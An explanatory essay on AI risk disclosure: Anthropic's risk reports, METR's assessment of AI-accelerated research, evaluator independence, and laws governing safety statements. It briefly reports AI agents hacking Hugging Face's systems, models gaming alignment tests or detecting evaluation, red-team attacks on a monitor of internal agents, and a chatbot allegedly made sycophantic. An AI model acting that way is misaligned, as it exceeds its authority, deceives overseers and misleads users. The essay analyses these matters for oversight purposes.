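Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026. It rated the risk from automated research, in which AI does the work of AI researchers, as "low". METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, reviewed the section on this risk in May and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had cited a survey of its own staff about how they used its models, but METR thought the survey's size and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could take over the work. Other evidence came from internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic only summarised. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not examined whether Anthropic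 was right to leave out the details.

The second report, published in mid-August, covered February to July and ran to 186 pages. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it on rud.is, Anthropic raised the risk of a model acting against its developers' intentions from "very low" to "low". It also revised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its automatic filters that its staff had missed for eleven months. The company could have chosen not to disclose the gap. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been sceptical of such reports but had changed his mind, assuming Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

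On automated research, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News sites repeated the statement, including Benzinga in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR had the private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared that version with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup just below a factor of 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

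The public sentence was therefore defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company was. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would also be true of a speed-up of 1.1. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". This is uncertainty compression by the company that wrote the assessment. Anthropic had a reason to prefer the milder wording, because its safety policy sets an early warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, and reaching it brings further duties.

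METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly twelve weeks after the report, and until then the public had only Anthropic's wording.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

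On the same day, METR published a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

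The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before}}$$

The result was 1.9, so a year of recent work produced nearly two years of progress at the old pace. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis, such as how to treat task difficulty, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. After also considering evidence beyond the benchmarks, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024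 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

METR's estimate covers every cause of faster progress, whereas Anthropic's August sentence was about the help its researchers got from AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old level. So the November headline does not prove the August sentence false, and METR's criticism relies on the private text and the indicator that gave 1.97.

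A careless reader could also take a much bigger number from the assessment. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Research may not speed up by as much, because an engineer may set up ten experiments in a day and still wait a week for the computers to run them.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers when a redaction mattered. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative. It gave Anthropic's reason, that the confidential details could help rival developers speed up, without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". In a post on X that Brinsa quotes, McCandlish conceded that the cuts made the findings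 harder for outsiders to verify, but defended the cuts because the details had commercial value and might teach competitors to work faster.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If the company has found a faster way to train models, publishing it would help every competitor, and people who fear a race between developers should not want that either. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. An outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed, because either one would lead Anthropic to remove the same paragraphs.

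Readers could check the benchmark scores of released models, which are public, and METR published its estimates, its ranges and a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe. That evidence included key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It matters most for judging whether the acceleration will continue. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that someone using only public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. Only the scores of unreleased models contradict that argument, and readers depend on Anthropic for those scores.

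METR could not check everything either. It worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this.

Coverage of the study dropped or misstated some of the caveats that remained after redaction. AP (2026) summarised the study as showing that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", leaving out the range and the condition about well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz kept the range but called it a confidence interval, although METR had only named figures that would not have surprised its staff.

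Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Mowshowitz supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would let legislators see the evidence without giving it to competitors, if nobody leaked it.

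### Are the warnings self-serving?

Anthropic's August sentence made the danger look smaller, but critics more often accuse AI companies of exaggerating it to advertise their models or win rules that suit them. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the second part of his essay We Must Pace the Frontier, which proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

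Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Sacks's charge has some merit, because strict rules burden small rivals most and a warning about a powerful model also advertises it.

The companies' best answer is to make commercial sacrifices. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. That delay is a modest sacrifice, and Anthropic chose its length. The proposed waiting period is a better answer to Sacks, because it would bind the companies with the strongest models and barely affect a small rival. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Elon Musk, had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Their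 support makes it less likely that the rules are designed to disadvantage Anthropic's closest competitors, but the established companies could still benefit together at the expense of newcomers.

METR's reviews are also evidence against the idea that AI companies simply exaggerate the dangers of their systems. A company doing that for publicity would have had good reason to announce in August that AI was doubling the speed of its research, but Anthropic chose the lower description. It may have had commercial reasons for that too, since crossing a threshold has consequences. Whether a company overstates or understates its risks probably depends on what the statement will trigger, so readers can't correct for the distortion by always assuming that a company's claims are too high or too low.

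Whether AI is speeding up research is a question of fact that does not depend on Amodei's motives, and anyone who doubts him should be able to examine the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, so Sacks could dismiss the finding without having to account for that evidence.

### What makes a reviewer independent

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the company's own conditions for evaluators. Anthropic wants them to understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong, hold no equity in the company they assess, and not depend on it financially or operationally. It argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors, and that evaluators with deep access can publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" instead. Such an evaluator still depends on the company in several ways, and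 METR's record shows how each kind of dependence works in practice.

METR protects its independence best in its funding. It took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It accepted free tokens from Anthropic, which it used mostly for data analysis, and it discloses that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and tokens. Research on frontier models is expensive without this support, so a company could make METR's work harder by withdrawing it. Job offers can also create conflicts of interest. One member of the team had been discussing a role at Anthropic, and received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Few people have the necessary skills, and the companies pay far more than a nonprofit can, so this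 will happen again.

Besides METR, Anthropic chose as reviewers SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm and Anthropic business partner. A company that picks its own reviewer can drop one that finds too many problems. But Anthropic did not end METR's access after METR's harsh review in May, and gave it much more access a few months later.

According to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same use of internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. METR's staff said the access had exceeded their expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

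Deeper access has so far come with heavier redaction:

| METR's publication | What METR worked from | Redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | the report, plus non-public answers | METR judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance and accurately marked |
| Report on four companies, covering February and March 2026 | company information on misalignment risks from internal AI agents | nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted |
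| Review of the August report on misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | none, though Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review |
| Assessment of research acceleration, 5 November 2026 | eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In the October 2025 review, METR (2025) could compare the redacted passages with Anthropic's public reasons for the redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and opened with a statement about redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made minor wording changes to their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* after Anthropic commented on it, but did not change their conclusions. They had seen only Anthropic's internal report, so they knew little that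 was worth redacting.

The right to state that a redaction mattered is one of the most useful terms in the November agreement. Without it, readers would have seen a short, cautious report and assumed it contained METR's whole case. The reviewer can't restore the missing text but can keep readers from taking its absence as agreement.

METR can publish what it learns from public models without being asked, but it needs an invitation to look inside a company, and it has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. A reviewer in that position may soften its wording without being told to, as an analyst who fears dismissal might. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly depends on the companies' cooperation. Outside reviewers may also be unable to check whether a company fixed the problems they found. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety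 nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

Cotra's essay, written six weeks before METR's assessment came out, raises a more basic problem. Auditing works when experts agree on the method, so that a second auditor would reach much the same result. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because training taught it to pass such tests. Cotra therefore argues that the evidence itself should be open, so that researchers can debate it and develop standards. The November assessment supports her argument. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers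 and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Outside researchers might have found a better interpretation or a mistake.

### A clearinghouse for evaluators

In the Federation of American Scientists memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a way to stop companies from choosing their reviewers. They point out that drug companies can't certify their own medicines, and that listed companies must have their accounts checked by auditors overseen by an independent board. They argue that the public still relies entirely on evaluations by AI developers or by reviewers the developers selected. "Entirely" is a slight overstatement, since government institutes also test models, and CAISI needed no permission from DeepSeek to evaluate models whose weights anyone could download.

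Garcia and Siegel Singh want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would oversee the private firms that audit AI, accredit them against minimum standards, fund the market so that new firms can enter it, and assign auditors to audits. The money would come from fees paid by companies that opt in. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less expert and more open to partisan influence.

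Assigning auditors is the strongest part of the plan, and there is good evidence for it from another field. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally picked and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid the auditors from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became more truthful, and the plants then cut their pollution.

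The clearinghouse's main weakness would be its funding. A company could stay out if it expected a bad audit, or leave and stop paying fees after getting one. The 2003 bank settlement avoided this problem by making the banks pay for independent research, though only for five years. Congress could make the fees compulsory, or government buyers could refuse unaudited models, but either would turn a voluntary scheme into the kind of regulation that the White House has resisted.

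The plan also puts auditors under a government body, which is itself open to the partisan pressure the plan is meant to protect them from. An administration that disliked an auditor's findings could tighten the accreditation rules or stop sending the firm work without editing any report, much as Kennedy changed the government's vaccine advice by replacing the committee. Assigning audits at random would make it harder to withhold work from a firm, but only if the firm kept its accreditation. It also would not settle who may redact the finished audit, which was the main problem in November.

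Accreditation also needs standards, and Cotra argues that nobody has them yet. In Gujarat, a second inspector could measure the same chimney again. But the METR staff who spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's data did not all agree about the speed-up, and a second team would need the company's permission to examine the same data.

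## Legal duties on company safety statements

METR's staff could study Anthropic's data only because Anthropic gave them access. Regulators and courts can demand a company's documents without its permission, and several laws also punish developers for misleading statements about risk. These laws protect different people, so a statement can be legal under one and illegal under another.

| Law | In force in December 2026? | Who sees the documents | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
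|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | yes | public, except summaries about internal use | state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | from 1 January 2027 | much as in California | attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | yes, but older models have until August 2027 | European Commission; the public gets summaries at most | European Commission | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
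| US securities law | yes | everyone | investors and the SEC | for investors' suits, up to the offering price of the shares |
| State consumer protection laws | yes | no required document | mainly state attorneys general | varies by state |

### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law deals only with catastrophic risk, not harms such as discrimination or job losses. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits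 without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

A large developer must publish its safety framework and justify any material change to it within 30 days. When it launches a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can include all of this. But the developer doesn't have to publish the assessments themselves, so readers can't compare the summaries with the underlying reports.

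The public sees even less about models that only the company's staff use. A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. If a company's most dangerous model is unreleased, a few state officials may be the only people outside the company who know about the danger.

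SB 53 lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No official has to approve a redaction. METR was able to tell readers in November that Anthropic's redactions had removed important evidence, but SB 53 does not give outside evaluators the right to do this.

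The law also bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead people about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban excludes statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the law does not define "misleading".

Anthropic's August statement that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" shows how hard this ban would be to enforce. The ban probably covers the statement, which concerned a threshold in the company's own framework. A prosecutor could point to the less certain private version, but Anthropic could answer that it had published what it believed, and it would probably win. The ban is therefore unlikely to stop companies from publishing statements that sound more certain than their private assessments, unless someone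 can prove bad faith.

Some people fear that the ban will make companies say less. One commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that companies are safest if they avoid discussing catastrophic risk in interviews and posts, especially when their views differ from the prevailing ones. The required summaries limit this effect, because a large developer must publish one when it launches a model. But an executive who is privately worried still has a legal reason to leave the subject to the system card.

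The penalties are small. According to a legislative analysis hosted by the California Legislature, lawmakers softened the bill by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, adding the good-faith exception and making the assessments of internal use confidential. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. Only the attorney general can sue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

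A large developer can also be fined for failing to follow its own framework, which makes its voluntary promises legally binding. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged in September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control. The threat of fines helps the public hold companies to their commitments, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to make the next framework vaguer.

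The limits of SB 53 became obvious after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Under the law, loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called leaving out such hacks a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

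### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person who knows that a public summary is milder than the private assessment. SB 53 bars developers from punishing "covered" employees who report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The Trump administration's dismissal of Michael Collins from the National Intelligence Council would have been harder to defend under a similar rule.

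The new section covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. It generally does not cover the communications staff who turn a system card into an announcement, although California's older whistleblower law still protects them if they report a violation. It also does not cover contractors, whom lawmakers removed from the bill, or an outside evaluator's staff, who work for a different employer. Nor does it protect anyone who goes to a journalist, which is how the public learned about NIST's unpublished red-teaming report.

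### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 was stricter than California's law in two ways. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a duty to give state officials access to unredacted safety protocols and a requirement for an annual independent audit with a published summary. Developers would have hired their own auditors, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did, but the law would still have required a review by someone outside the company.

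Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the same law firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought New York's law close to California's, which requires no audit. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two states now have identical requirements for safety frameworks and launch reports.

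New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law mainly in speed and supervision. Joe Braidwood, who runs a company that sells AI compliance services, puts New York's deadline for reporting incidents at 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk says this office will share enforcement with the attorney general. The office could, for example, specify how a company must describe a redaction, which California's attorney general can only argue about in court.

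The federal government wants to override such laws. Hochul first signed the RAISE Act days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation, as the National Law Review noted. The order can't repeal state laws, but it told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to replace them. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. SB 53 yields to any federal law that preempts it, but it remained in force in autumn 2026. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described continuing checks on the AI industry's compliance with California's laws.

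### The European code and its regulator

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted its safety and security chapter. The code is voluntary, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way.

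Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must adopt a safety framework before releasing a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the framework must cover the risks they look for, what triggers an evaluation and who is responsible. For each model, they also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the risks they found and why they judged them acceptable. The public has no right to these reports. Companies publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial details. The AI Office may therefore be well informed while everyone else depends on the system card. Europeans also complained that regulators had information about glyphosate that the public did not.

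California's SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose how far outsiders were involved in evaluation, whereas the code requires independent evaluators, with two exemptions. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The second exemption depends partly on comparing benchmark scores, which are weaker evidence when a model can tell it is being tested. The code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time.

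These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company earning at Anthropic's recent rate for a full year, 3% would be about $2 billion.

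The Commission can also fine a company that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. Because this covers incomplete information, a company that tells the Commission only "not yet by a factor of 2" and withholds its range takes a larger risk than it would under SB 53. The AI Act's penalty for misleading information covers only what the company tells regulators, so it does not apply if the company uses the same words in a blog post.

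### Misstatements in a share offering

American securities law does almost the opposite, requiring companies to put their warnings in a public document. A company selling shares to the public for the first time must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the SEC and explain in it the main risks to the investment. It may redact certain details in the contracts it attaches, but not a warning that investors need.

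Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, included an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't.

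Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The SEC declared it effective on 18 November, and Anthropic (2026) announced that day that 980 million shares would sell at $83 each. For an investor who still holds the shares, the basic claim is

$$\text{damages per share} = 83 - \text{value of the share when the investor sues}$$

A fall of $10 could therefore cost Anthropic up to $9.8 billion if every buyer sued and won, though the company could reduce this by proving that something else caused the fall. No AI safety law carries a penalty nearly that large.

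*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) tracks how one paragraph changed across three versions while the offering was under way. In October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that it had failed to identify one in the past. By then it also expected that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and removed a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded it.

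American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something *might* happen when it already has. That probably explains the second version, because "may not identify" was misleading if Anthropic had already missed an acceleration. The third version came five days after METR's reviews and eight days before the document took legal effect. It is unclear whether METR, the company's lawyers or new internal forecasts prompted the change.

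The last version is still hard to check. Anthropic's policy counts the threshold as met if the company observes or expects a doubling and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. Counting expected doublings is sensible because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produces them. But Zinner notes that Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. In its 2015 Omnicare decision, the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. A buyer could argue that Anthropic left out such facts. Anthropic could reply that it had labelled its statement as an expectation and promised further reports.

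Investors might never bring such a case. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a business plan based on using AI to build better AI, in which Anthropic claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Shareholders may therefore welcome the threshold that safety researchers see as a warning. Under section 11, buyers can recover only their losses, so if the shares rise, nobody can use it to punish a misleading statement about danger.

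### Does liability make companies candid?

The three versions are evidence that liability can bring out facts. Anthropic's embarrassing admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration appeared in a document for which the company could be sued. Zinner found no separate announcement of the threshold in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that this one model had *not* met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the system card would have missed the news.

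But the same liability encourages companies to list every imaginable danger. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) highlighted the warning that the company's products could pose an "existential risk to humanity". Mowshowitz, who read the relevant parts closely, thought Anthropic had mentioned this risk only briefly and was playing it down. He called such filings mostly "repetitious boilerplate". Both accounts can be right, because a company can include a warning and still give it little weight.

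Evidence from other companies' filings is also mixed. The accounting scholar Karen Nelson and the law professor Adam Pritchard studied risk warnings before and after the SEC made them compulsory in annual reports in 2005. While the warnings were voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued listed more risks, updated them more and described them more readably. Companies at lower risk improved their warnings once the rule took effect. These findings suggest that the threat of a lawsuit improves disclosure, although companies that expect lawsuits may also have more to disclose.

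Drug labels show a drawback of legal duties to disclose risks. Manufacturers can be sued for failing to warn patients, and a 2011 study of more than 5,000 American labels found an average of about 70 possible side effects on each. Patients can't easily tell which ones matter. Liability seems to be effective at making companies disclose risks, but not at making them put the most important ones first.

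The SEC keeps every version of a registration statement online, so anyone can compare them, as Zinner did with the three paragraphs. System cards mostly lack this safeguard.

### Calling a product safe

State consumer protection laws are older and broader. They generally ban deceptive statements to customers, whether or not the danger is catastrophic, and don't require a company to publish any particular document. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), their main allegations are that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable to win users' trust, misled consumers about its safety and failed to disclose known risks. The states say that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous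 medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others.

Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, as saying, "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans." OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and OpenAI could fairly ask why they sued only one company. But Florida had already sued in June, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

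The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless the developer can show that it is aligned with human values. That demand goes well beyond correcting a safety claim, and a judge may doubt that a law against deceptive selling allows such a restriction.

California followed on 16 November with a lawsuit filed in San Francisco, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026). In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026), attorney general Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. An Associated Press story, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026), also mentions deceptive safety claims. Public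 nuisance is a centuries-old legal concept covering harm to a whole community, so it does not depend on SB 53's narrow list of incidents.

Courts usually judge a consumer claim by the overall impression it gives, much as the FDA judges drug advertising, so a caveat deep in a system card may not excuse a reassuring advertisement. But courts tolerate vague boasting, which lawyers call puffery. If a company promises that its parental controls block a certain kind of conversation, a state can test that claim, but OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" might well count as puffery. Companies therefore have a legal reason to advertise safety in general terms.

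The suits may be most useful for the evidence they uncover. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, and the eight states can demand documents as their cases proceed. If the states settle early, most of those documents could stay private unless they insist on publication, as states did with the tobacco companies in 1998.
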